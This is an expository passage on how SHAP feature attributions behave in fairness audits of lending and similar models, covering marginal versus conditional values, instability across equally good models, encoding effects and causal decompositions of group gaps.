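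The lending example has no impossible people, because all four combinations of $A$ and $M$ occur. Suppose, however, that everyone in group 1 had a steady job history and nobody in group 0 did. Three different formulas would then give every actual applicant the same score:

| Score | Marginal value of $A$ (size) | Conditional value of $A$ (size) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 + 0.02A + 0.40M$ | 0.01 | 0.105 |
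| $0.30 + 0.42M$ | 0 | 0.105 |
| $0.30 + 0.42A$ | 0.21 | 0.105 |

The gap between the groups is 0.42 in every row. The formulas differ only for people who don't exist, such as a member of group 0 with a steady job history, and the marginal values depend on those people. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found a similar result in the 1994 census data. Two neural networks made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the records. In one, the marginal value of sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both. The zero reflected how that network responded to the entry for sex and didn't show that the predictions for real men and women had hardly changed.

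### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. The marginal version is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits someone using the model to learn about the world. The researchers support each half of this argument with an experiment.

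In the half about the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected mathematically, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal value, while the conditional ranking can put features near the top that the model barely uses. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing any other, which may be unrealistic for features such as income and debt.

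The data experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values gave a similar improvement when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

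A third experiment is closest to the fairness problem. Using health survey records for 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit, and the other features received relatively less. They suggest that an auditor could use the same approach to detect a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, but note that a simple correlation analysis could also find the proxies.

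Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues offer further evidence for the "true to the data" reading. They trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug to the inputs agreed with that drug's conditional value in the original model. So when a model predicts well, a large conditional value for sex may mainly show that sex helps predict the outcome, which one could learn without the model.

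### Costs on both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". In their account, the disagreement is about indirect influence, or whether a feature should get credit if changing it alone does not change the model's output but it is a statistical proxy for a feature that matters. Some researchers want to give it credit because this can expose redlining, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use.

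To count indirect influence, an analyst has to know how every subset of features predicts the rest. The 14 features in the census data form 16,384 subsets. Nobody has enough records to estimate all of these relationships directly, so the analyst has to build a second model of how the features are related, and that model's errors end up in the attributions.

The analyst also has to decide which features to include in the explanation. Since the conditional version can credit features that the model never reads, the list could go on indefinitely, and adding one can change the values of the others. Kumar and colleagues show this with a duplicate feature. Suppose the bank's records contain a second column that always matches $A$, such as membership of a club that admits all of group 1 and nobody else. Including it reduces the mean conditional value of $A$ from 0.068 to 0.044. The duplicate also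 gets 0.044, and their combined value is 0.089, more than the original 0.068. Two auditors could therefore correctly calculate different values for the same attribute in the same model.

The marginal version avoids both problems, but it runs the model on records of people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that developers construct by multiplying two others. In almost any record that mixes values from different people, that feature will not equal the product of the other two, and the model's output will have little to do with anything it has learned.

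Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, seek a compromise between the two. They agree that marginal values are too sensitive to how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and they fault conditional values for depending too heavily on the data distribution. Their version sets inputs as the marginal one does but evaluates the model only on realistic records, so the analyst has to decide what counts as realistic. Blöbaum and Minorics were two of the three authors who defended the marginal version in 2019.

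### What each version can tell an auditor

A marginal value measures how much the model relies on a feature, which is the right quantity for an auditor who suspects that a lender uses sex directly. A conditional value measures how much learning someone's group changes our expectation of their score, averaged over the different things we might already know about them. It can be large even when the model uses only proxies for group membership.

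Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, show how the choice of explanation can depend on the setting. They use a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. In a court, the first input is whether a convict has reoffended before, and the second is race. They think the convict should get the marginal explanation, which gives race no credit and so shows "the absence of racial bias in the model". In a hospital, the first input is a high heart rate and the second is obesity. A patient should see some credit go to obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack.

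That zero for race does not rule out racial disparities in the model's scores. If previous convictions are more common in one racial group, perhaps because the police watch it more closely, the model will still give that group higher risk scores.

Michiels and colleagues prefer to report both kinds of information, so they split the conditional value into a direct part and a part that runs through dependent features. In the lending example, 0.067 splits into a direct part of 0.007 and a dependent part of 0.06, and 0.073 splits into 0.013 and 0.06. The dependent part equals the value assigned to $A$ when the model ignored it.

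Neither version gives the group gap. In the lending example, marginal values stayed the same while the gap ranged from −0.22 to 0.42. The conditional calculation does contain the gap, because when $A$ comes first, the step of 0.13 is the distance from the overall average to the average of group 1, which is half the gap of 0.26. But the Shapley formula averages this step with others in which job history is already known. With $d$ features, the step in which $A$ comes first has a weight of $1/d$, or one-fourteenth in the census data. The conditional value can also be positive when there is no gap. In the earlier variant of the bank's model that subtracts 0.24 for membership of group 1, the two groups have equal average scores, but the mean conditional value of $A$ is still 0.038.

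The conditional value is not a causal effect either. Steady job histories might be more common in group 1 because employers discriminate against group 0, or because the groups tend to live in regions with different labour markets. The joint distribution of $A$ and $M$, and therefore every conditional value, could be the same in both cases. Rozenfeld makes the point by considering the two averaged steps separately. The step of 0.13 would be the right credit for $A$ if group membership affected job history, and the step of 0.004 would be right if job history affected group membership. The conditional value of 0.067 is their average and is right in neither case. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use conditional values when features are correlated. That conclusion is too strong for an auditor who only wants to detect an association, but the argument is a good reason not to call the result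 an effect. Causal Shapley values replace the average with assumptions about which variable affects which. Marginal values do have a narrow causal meaning, since they concern a change to an entry in a record that leaves the person's job history as it was.

### Software and reporting

SHAP's default settings often produce marginal values. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, computes them by default, according to Sarpong and Commey. TreeSHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees, computes them in its "interventional" mode. Its other mode, called "path-dependent", estimates the missing features from how the training records split at each branch of the trees.

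Researchers disagree about whether the path-dependent mode is conditional. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but they note that it can't credit a feature the model doesn't use, because the trees hold no information about that feature. In the LSD experiment, its results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones. Aas and colleagues found that it could be highly inaccurate for dependent features. An auditor who wants conditional values needs a tool designed for them, such as *shapr*, the R package Aas and colleagues released.

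In their 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey say that the old argument over which version is correct is usually ill-posed. The two versions agree when features are independent and generally differ otherwise, so they call a "Shapley value" reported without its value function "underdetermined". For tabular data, they recommend using marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values where the correlations are structural and meaningful. In a fairness audit, the correlations between $A$ and the other columns are often what worries the auditor, so the default alone will rarely be enough.

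People may find a less realistic version of SHAP easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every missing feature independently, which produces even more impossible combinations of features than the usual marginal version.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and illustrate it with a credit model. Their sample report lists the output (the probability of default), the 14 features, the 1,000 reference records and the value function, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The choice of reference records can change an attribution substantially. If the bank in the lending example used only group 0 as its reference, the marginal value of $A$ for a member of group 1 would double from 0.01 to 0.02.

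A report for a fairness audit should also state whether $A$ was an input to the model or was included only in the explanation, and whether the attributions are for scores or decisions. For the lending example, the entry might read: "The average absolute attribution of $A$ to the score, over all applicants, is 0.01 for marginal SHAP with all applicants as the reference, and 0.068 for conditional SHAP with $A$ and $M$ as the only features. $A$ is an input to the model. The groups' average scores differ by 0.26."

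## Can training, encoding or averaging make an attribute look weak?

A sensitive attribute can get a small attribution because of the random seed used in training, how a column is coded, or the small size of the group it marks. The group disparity can stay the same in all these cases.

### Equally good models

Many models can fit the same data almost equally well. The bank in the lending example might end up with any of these three scores. The middle one matches the true repayment rates. The error is the expected squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

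| Score | Error | Disparity | Bar for $A$ | Bar for $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.293 + 0.433M$ | 0.2076 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.217 |
| $0.30 + 0.02A + 0.40M$ | 0.2074 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| $0.32 + 0.08A + 0.30M$ | 0.2090 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The errors differ by less than 1 percent. On a test set of 1,000 applicants, the third model would have a lower error than the true one by chance about one time in twelve. At a cut-off of 0.5, all three models approve the same people, but the bar for $A$ ranges from nothing to more than a quarter of the length of the bar for $M$. Weight can move between the two features because they overlap. Most members of group 1 have a steady job history, so for most people it makes little difference which feature adds the points.

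Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends that if some of the nearly equally accurate models for predicting reoffending do not rely on race or gender, developers should use one of those. Doing so does not necessarily reduce the disparity. The model in the first row of the table ignores $A$ and has the same disparity as the others.

### How training divides the credit

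When features are nearly interchangeable, the learning method largely determines which of them gets the weight. A lasso, the regression that Chen and colleagues used on gene data, may keep a near-duplicate of the sensitive attribute and drop the attribute itself. The attribute's marginal value is then exactly zero.

Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Suppose that age and length of credit history predict default equally well, and that the first tree happens to split on credit history. This removes part of the signal the two features share, and what remains slightly favours credit history, so later trees tend to return to it. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found in simulations that this imbalance in feature importance grew steadily as trees were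 added to a single model. A model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible feature rankings of any method they tried.

Under idealised assumptions, the feature that comes first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the competing feature, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times the credit. The imbalance was milder in simulations at the same correlation. The leading feature had about twice as many splits as the competing features when each tree made a single split, and 1.3 times as many when the trees were three levels deep.

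Random forests are less prone to this problem. Each tree trains separately on its own random sample of the data, so accidents of training largely cancel out, and equally useful features get nearly equal credit. Grau and colleagues used a random forest in their census study, so an accident of training is unlikely to explain the low rank of sex there.

### The range over all good models

One response is to ask how much any good model could rely on the attribute. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a ratio based on permutation importance:

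$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected error of } f}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio among all models of a chosen type whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model.

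Their main application was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts used to assess the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The researchers had no access to the tool, only to its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They took 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian and trained flexible regression models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They set $\epsilon$ at a tenth of the models' cross-validation error.

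| Features scrambled together | Ratio in the reference model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Among good models of this type, scrambling race and sex raised error by at most 56 percent, while scrambling the other three features raised it by at least 77 percent. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex played between no role and a modest role in COMPAS scores. These limits across all good models are much stronger evidence than the single figure of 1.09, which might have been different with another analyst's model.

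The conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS relied on them or on proxies missing from the data, which nobody outside the company could check. It also does not show how much racial information came in through the second row. As the researchers point out, prior convictions can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. The range therefore does not limit how large the gap between Black and White defendants' scores could be.

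*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures computed over a set of good models are unstable when the data change slightly, so the range of importance values across those models can itself be unreliable.

### When the ranking is a coin flip

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when good models disagree about the order of features, no ranking can at once match what each model relies on, stay the same from one training run to the next, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose one good model relies more on age than on credit history, and another does the reverse. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two features first, so if it stays the same for both models, it is wrong about one model. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

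To find out how often this happens, they trained 20 boosted-tree models, differing only in their random seeds, on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the SHAP order differed from the pair's most common order in more than a tenth of the models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. The 68 percent is not a failure rate for fairness audits, because a single pair can make a data set unstable and they don't report how often that pair included a sensitive attribute.

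Feature rankings become unstable when two features are correlated and have similar true importance. If their importance differs, the stronger one will consistently rank higher. In a breast cancer data set, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in 2 percent. The most relevant case for lending is a set of 32,581 loans from LendingClub. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no feature pairs were unstable. A low rank for age in such data would not be due to the choice of random seed.

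Where both conditions hold, an audit can go seriously wrong. Caraker and colleagues consider an auditor who flags a proxy, such as zip code, if it ranks above an ordinary feature, such as income bracket. If the two features are collinear and about equally important, the chance of a flag is close to one half. Conditional SHAP values do not help if the features have equal effects and the same place in the causal structure. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection varied across 25 models for 43 percent of 6,602 rejected loan applicants.

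Two auditors who examine the same trained model with the same settings will get the same SHAP values, apart from any sampling error. Chance affects the values earlier, when the lender trains the model. A lender could train several models, keep the one in which the sensitive attribute has the smallest SHAP bar, and truthfully report that model's values.

### What averaging over models can fix

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models independently, computing each feature's global SHAP score in each model, and averaging the scores. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal scores. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. In simulations in the companion paper on boosting, retraining with new seeds alone worked about as well as a more complicated procedure that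 also varied the models' settings.

Twenty-five models will not always be enough. To keep the error rate for a pair of features at about 5 percent, the number required is roughly

$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average scores and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For the tumour measurements, the formula gives about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8 percent of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so averages of that size had little room to differ.

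A first step that takes less computation is to train five models and test whether the difference in importance between two correlated features is clearly larger than its variation across the models. If it isn't, the report should describe the features as tied and give their importance as a group. The test needs a real source of variation between models. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, produces the same rankings for every seed when its random sampling of rows and columns is switched off, so the rankings look perfectly stable. The instability reappears when the models are trained on different subsets of the data.

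An average over 25 models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not the one model that decides people's loans. In the lending table, averaging the three rows would give $A$ a bar of about 0.017, which is wrong for all three. An auditor should therefore report the deployed model's value alongside the range from retrained models. If the deployed model is at the bottom of that range, the lender should explain how it chose that model.

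### Bands and columns

Developers often group ages into bands before they train a model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects SHAP, using 2018 census survey records for 46,144 people in Virginia. A boosted-tree model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. For one person, exact age was the most important feature, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced the person's age with the median for their band. The absolute value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model was the same.

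Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for each year of age and the average age is 45. Under the linear formula, a 25-year-old applicant's age has an attribution of $0.01 \times (25 - 45) = -0.20$. If the explanation puts everyone under 50 into one band and replaces their ages with the band's median of 36, the attribution shrinks to $0.01 \times (36 - 45) = -0.09$ because 36 is closer to the average.

In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time they changed the age bands. Age became more important as the number of bands increased. Replacing exact age with five or ten bands moved its rank by as much as 20 places for some people, and where age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. The data had only eight original features, but a shift of 20 places was possible because the researchers had split the categorical ones into many columns. Similarly, merging White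 people with Black or Asian people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

If only the explanation groups ages into bands, a low value for age is misleading because the unchanged model still responds to exact age. If developers retrain the model on the bands, a low value may be accurate, because the new model cannot use age alone to distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old in the same band, though it may still distinguish them by length of credit history. In both cases, someone who wants to hide the use of age can choose the bands that make it look least important.

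The remedy is to explain the model using the exact inputs it receives when it scores people, and to ask how the developers made those inputs from the original records. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data decisions. Auditors should always measure the disparity from the original records. They can then compare approval rates for people in their twenties and fifties, for example, even if the model groups ages into 18 to 49 and 50 and over.

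Splitting an attribute into several columns can also shorten its bar. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as race into one yes-or-no column for each value. Suppose the bank replaces $A$ with a column for group 1 and a column for group 0, and the model adds 0.01 for the first and subtracts 0.01 for the second. With the constant adjusted to 0.31, every applicant's score is the same as before, but each column now has a bar of 0.005, half the original length.

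Hwang and colleagues deal with this by adding up the values of all the columns that belong to one attribute. The analyst has to add them before dropping the signs. If the model instead adds 0.03 for group 1 and 0.01 for group 0, with a constant of 0.29, the scores are again unchanged. For a member of group 1, the two columns then have values of +0.015 and −0.005, which add up to the correct 0.01. Without the signs, they would add up to 0.02, twice the right answer. A tool that treats the columns as a single feature throughout the calculation is better still, because it never has to run the model on someone who belongs to both groups or to neither.

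### Small groups

Averaging over people can hide a large penalty even when the model uses the attribute directly and there are no proxies at all. Suppose a model adds $b$ points for members of a group, where $b$ may be negative, and the group makes up a share $p$ of the population. The attribution is $b(1-p)$ for each member and $-bp$ for everyone else. Dropping the signs and averaging gives

$$I_A = p \cdot |b|(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot |b|p = 2|b|p(1-p).$$

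The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the population splits evenly, and it shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller. Here is what happens when a model takes 20 points (0.20) off each member's score:

| Group's share | Value for each member | Value for everyone else | Length of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.100 |
| 20% | −0.16 | +0.04 | 0.064 |
| 5% | −0.19 | +0.01 | 0.019 |
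| 1% | −0.198 | +0.002 | 0.004 |

In every row, the penalty adds 0.20 to the gap between the groups' average scores. As the group shrinks, each member's attribution grows, but the bar gets shorter because the average includes fewer members.

An ordinary feature that adds 5 points for half of the population has a bar of $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, longer than the 5 percent minority's 0.019. The chart therefore places a 5-point bonus above a 20-point penalty. This matters little for sex, which usually divides a population roughly in half, but it can matter a great deal for disability, many ethnic minorities and small religious groups.

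For an additive model, the analyst can undo the effect by dividing the bar by $2p(1-p)$, which turns 0.019 back into 0.20. Another method, which also works for other models, is to average the signed attributions separately for members and non-members. This shows the minority's average of −0.19. If race takes up several columns, the analyst should first add up each person's values across those columns and then average the totals within each racial group.

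## How does reliance on an attribute differ from the attribute's causal effect?

An auditor who has dealt with all these problems may know exactly how much the bank's model relies on $A$ and still not know how much group membership affects a person's chances of a loan. Growing up in the other group might have changed an applicant's schooling, employers and job history, which would have changed the score.

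### Three comparisons

Someone who asks how much group membership matters to the bank's scores could mean any of these:

| Comparison | What changes | Result in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Two entries in one record | The value entered for $A$; the rest of the record stays as it was | 0.02 |
| Two versions of one person's life | Group membership, or how other people perceive it, and everything that follows from it | On average 0.02 if membership has no influence on job history, 0.26 if it accounts for the whole difference in job histories |
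| Two existing groups | The people | 0.26 |

Marginal SHAP values compare two entries for the same attribute in one record, while the demographic parity difference compares two existing groups. Causal fairness research tries to compare two versions of one person's life, which is usually what people mean by the effect of sex or race. Nobody can determine that effect from the model or the records alone, because each applicant lives only one of those versions.

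In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use an example to show why changing a model's input is different from changing the quantity it represents. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales will predict more drownings if someone enters a higher sales figure, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings.

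They then prove that, under certain conditions, changing an entry has a nonzero average effect on the prediction exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the true conditional probabilities, there must be no unobserved variables, no feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and the statistical dependencies in the data must match the causal structure. The result covers only direct causes. If sex affects income entirely through occupation, and occupation is a feature, changing the entry for sex does not change the prediction.

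The average direct effect can also be zero because effects of opposite sign cancel. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a start-up where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and the gap is reversed among older applicants. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect of sex is zero. SHAP avoids this cancellation because it drops the signs before averaging. For a model that reproduced these hiring rates, the SHAP bar for sex would be about 0.05.

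### The score and the outcome

An attribute's effect on the model's score can also differ from its effect on the real outcome. The two are easy to confuse in the lending example because the bank's scores match the true repayment rates. Once the bank deletes $A$ and refits the model, group membership has no direct effect on the score, but it may still have one on repayment.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, distinguish a model's reliance on an attribute from the attribute's causal effect by defining each causal effect twice, once for the prediction and once for the outcome. They suggest that if society accepts a causal pathway as legitimate, the effect along it should be the same size for the prediction as for the outcome. A model could fail this test by exaggerating a real difference.

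An audit of a lender's model mainly concerns effects on the score. These are easier to establish because the auditor can run the model and see how the score depends on its inputs. To learn how the inputs depend on group membership, the auditor still needs evidence from outside the model.

### Dividing the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim call the demographic parity difference the "total variation" and divide it into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the score. The indirect effect runs through mediators, variables that the attribute affects and that in turn affect the score. The spurious effect comes from common causes or other non-causal association. They credit the decomposition to Zhang and Bareinboim (2018).

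To write it down, let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the scores a person would get as a member of group 0 or group 1, with job history following from membership. Let $f_{1,M_0}$ be the score if the record showed group 1 but the person had the job history of someone who had lived in group 0. The three effects are

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}[f_{1,M_0} - f_0 \mid A=0],$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{E}[f_{1,M_0} - f_1 \mid A=0],$$

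$$\text{SE} = \mathbb{E}[f_1 \mid A=0] - \mathbb{E}[f_1 \mid A=1],$$

and the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0] = \text{DE} - \text{IE} - \text{SE}.$$

The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because they are measured from group 1 to group 0, while the direct effect is measured from group 0 to group 1. If group 1 has the advantage at every step, the indirect and spurious effects are negative, so subtracting them increases the gap.

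If group membership is the only reason job histories differ between the bank's two groups, it accounts for the whole 0.60 difference in their rates of steady job history. Suppose instead that a family's region of origin influences both its group and the labour market its children enter. Three-quarters of group 1 and one-quarter of group 0 come from the better region. The chance of a steady job history starts at 10 percent. Coming from the better region raises it by 40 percentage points, and belonging to group 1 raises it by another 40. The groups' rates are still 80 and 20 percent, but region now accounts for $0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20$ of the 0.60 difference, or one-third.

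| Average score | Membership alone shifts job history | Region causes a third of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Group 0 with the entry for $A$ changed to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group 0 if its members had belonged to group 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Group 1 as it is | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The differences between successive rows are the direct, indirect and spurious contributions. If group membership causes the entire shift in job history, these are 0.02, 0.24 and 0. If region causes a third of the shift, they are 0.02, 0.16 and 0.08. In the formula, the indirect and spurious terms are negative and are subtracted, so the second case is $0.02 - (-0.16) - (-0.08) = 0.26$.

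The bank's records of $A$ and $M$ look the same in both cases, and so does its model. The marginal attributions and the gap are therefore the same too, and neither can show how much of the gap is an effect of group membership. (Shapley methods that use a causal graph can give different answers for the two cases, but only because the analyst supplies a different graph.)

Recording each applicant's region would help if the analyst also knew how region and group membership are related. If families could move freely but landlords in the better region turned group 0 away, region would be a consequence of membership and therefore a second mediator, and the 0.08 would be part of the indirect effect.

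When a model has interactions, the size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the bank added another 0.10 for applicants who belong to group 1 and also have a steady job history, and that membership alone shifts job history. The gap would be 0.34. Changing the entry for $A$ first gives a direct effect of 0.04 and an indirect effect of 0.30. Changing job histories first gives a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.24. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders, which gives 0.07 and 0.27. Shapley values also average over orders.

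The parts can also cancel out. In another of their invented companies, the hiring of accountants depends only on a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, and older applicants do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger on average. An indirect effect of 14 points in women's favour offsets a spurious effect of 14 points against them, so both sexes are hired at the same rate. A SHAP chart of the hiring rule would show no contribution from sex, and the demographic parity difference would also be zero, even though being a woman raises an applicant's chances.

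### Berkeley admissions

Admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975, are the standard example of a gap that runs through a mediator. In the data that Plečko and Bareinboim use, men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. The usual explanation is that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

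Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the gap with a simplified university whose rates are illustrative. It has only two kinds of department. The sciences admit 80 percent of applicants and the arts and humanities admit 10 percent, whatever the applicant's gender. Seventy percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to the sciences. The overall admission rates are then

$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.59 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.45.$$

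An analyst who compares men and women within each kind of department finds no gap. Statisticians call this conditioning on a mediator. It closes the path through department choice and leaves only the direct path, so it is a sensible way to check whether admissions officers favour men.

The overall gap would not settle that suspicion. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine opponents of the university who claim that its officers ignore the department and add 14 points to a man's chances. That would produce the same overall gap, but it would also produce a 14-point gap within each kind of department, and the simplified university has no gap within either kind.

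A model that reproduced the simplified university's admission rates would have a marginal SHAP value of zero for gender and a bar of 0.336 for department. The zero agrees with the comparison within departments because both hold the department fixed. Both also leave out whatever led fewer women to apply to the sciences. If gender influenced that choice, the whole 14 points are an indirect effect of gender. The decomposition doesn't show whether the university should answer for an indirect effect, which is a legal and moral question.

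### Causes that nobody recorded

To calculate these effects from data, an analyst has to make assumptions about unmeasured causes. Plečko and Bareinboim use a template called the standard fairness model, in which the analyst sorts the variables into the attribute, the confounders (which the attribute does not affect), the mediators and the outcome. An arrow from one of these to another means only that the first may affect the second, so the analyst makes assumptions by leaving arrows out. The main assumption is that no two of the four share an unmeasured cause, except possibly the attribute and the confounders. The analyst doesn't need to know how the mediators affect one another.

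If this assumption fails, conditioning on a mediator can give the wrong direct effect. Suppose that family savings, which the bank does not record, help people both to keep a steady job and to repay. Half of each group has savings. Belonging to group 1 raises the chance of a steady job history by 60 points and savings raise it by 40, starting from zero, so the groups' rates are again 80 and 20 percent. The true repayment rates are

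$$0.24 + 0.08A + 0.30M + 0.16S,$$

where $S$ is 1 for people with savings.

In group 0, everyone with a steady job history has savings, while in group 1 only 62.5 percent of them do. Comparing people with the same job history therefore leaves a difference in savings, which conceals $0.16 \times 0.375 = 0.06$ of the 0.08 advantage. The same happens among people without a steady job history. The recorded repayment rates are exactly those of the original lending example, and at the same job history they differ between the groups by only 0.02, a quarter of the direct effect on repayment.

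The savings do not change the effects on the bank's score, because the score depends only on $A$ and $M$. The direct effect of $A$ on the score is still 0.02. An auditor of the score can therefore ignore unmeasured causes of both job history and repayment, but not unmeasured causes of both job history and group membership, such as region.

Cheng and colleagues similarly find that when some direct causes of the outcome are unobserved, a feature that causes nothing can still affect the model's prediction. They advise against any causal interpretation if an unobserved direct cause also has no parent or child among the observed features. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) mention that analysts who cannot rule out hidden causes can sometimes calculate a range for each effect.

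### Counterfactual fairness

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a prediction as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same for that person had their sensitive attribute been different. Everything the attribute affects changes with it, so the criterion concerns the attribute's total effect, both direct and indirect.

The version of the bank's score that ignores $A$ is $0.31 + 0.40M$. If group membership affects job history, this score is still not counterfactually fair, because some members of group 0 would have had a steady job history, and a score 0.40 higher, if they had been in group 1. If instead the whole association between $A$ and $M$ came from region, changing only a person's group membership would not change the score, so the score would be counterfactually fair with the same gap of 0.24.

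Kusner and colleagues would probably object to that last conclusion. They expected analysts to treat the causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too, which means region would have to change along with $A$. Plečko and Bareinboim think this expectation is too demanding, since analysts often see that an attribute is associated with something like age or location without having data on why.

They also point out that a total effect of zero can conceal discrimination. In one of their examples, women outperform men by one unit and the company pays for performance, but an executive's subconscious bias lowers women's salaries by one unit. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the company underpays women for their work.

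Their most practical criticism is that the criterion applies to individuals, and data about groups can't show what would have happened to an individual. Even if the bank knew that group membership was the only cause of the difference in job histories, at least two accounts would fit the data and give the same average effect. In the first, the 20 percent of group 0 with a steady job history would also have had one in group 1, and another 60 percent would have gained one, so 40 percent of the group would have kept the same score. In the second, the 20 percent would have lost theirs and the other 80 percent would have gained one, so everyone's score would have changed. Choosing between these accounts requires a complete causal model, including the function that determines each variable, and no lender has one. The averages in the decomposition require only a graph and its assumptions.

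### Sex and income in the census data

In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) applied the standard fairness model to a revised version of the census income records. They analysed people's recorded incomes, not a model's predictions. In their first graph, education is a confounder and weekly working hours are a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect of sex.

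That seems hard to reconcile with the global SHAP score of only 0.014 for sex in the random forest that Grau and colleagues trained on census income records. Part of the difference comes from the units. About a third of the people in the records are women, so a model that added 16 points for men would have a global SHAP score of about $2 \times 0.16 \times 0.33 \times 0.67 = 0.07$ for sex. But this is still five times the forest's score, which would correspond to about 3 points in an additive model.

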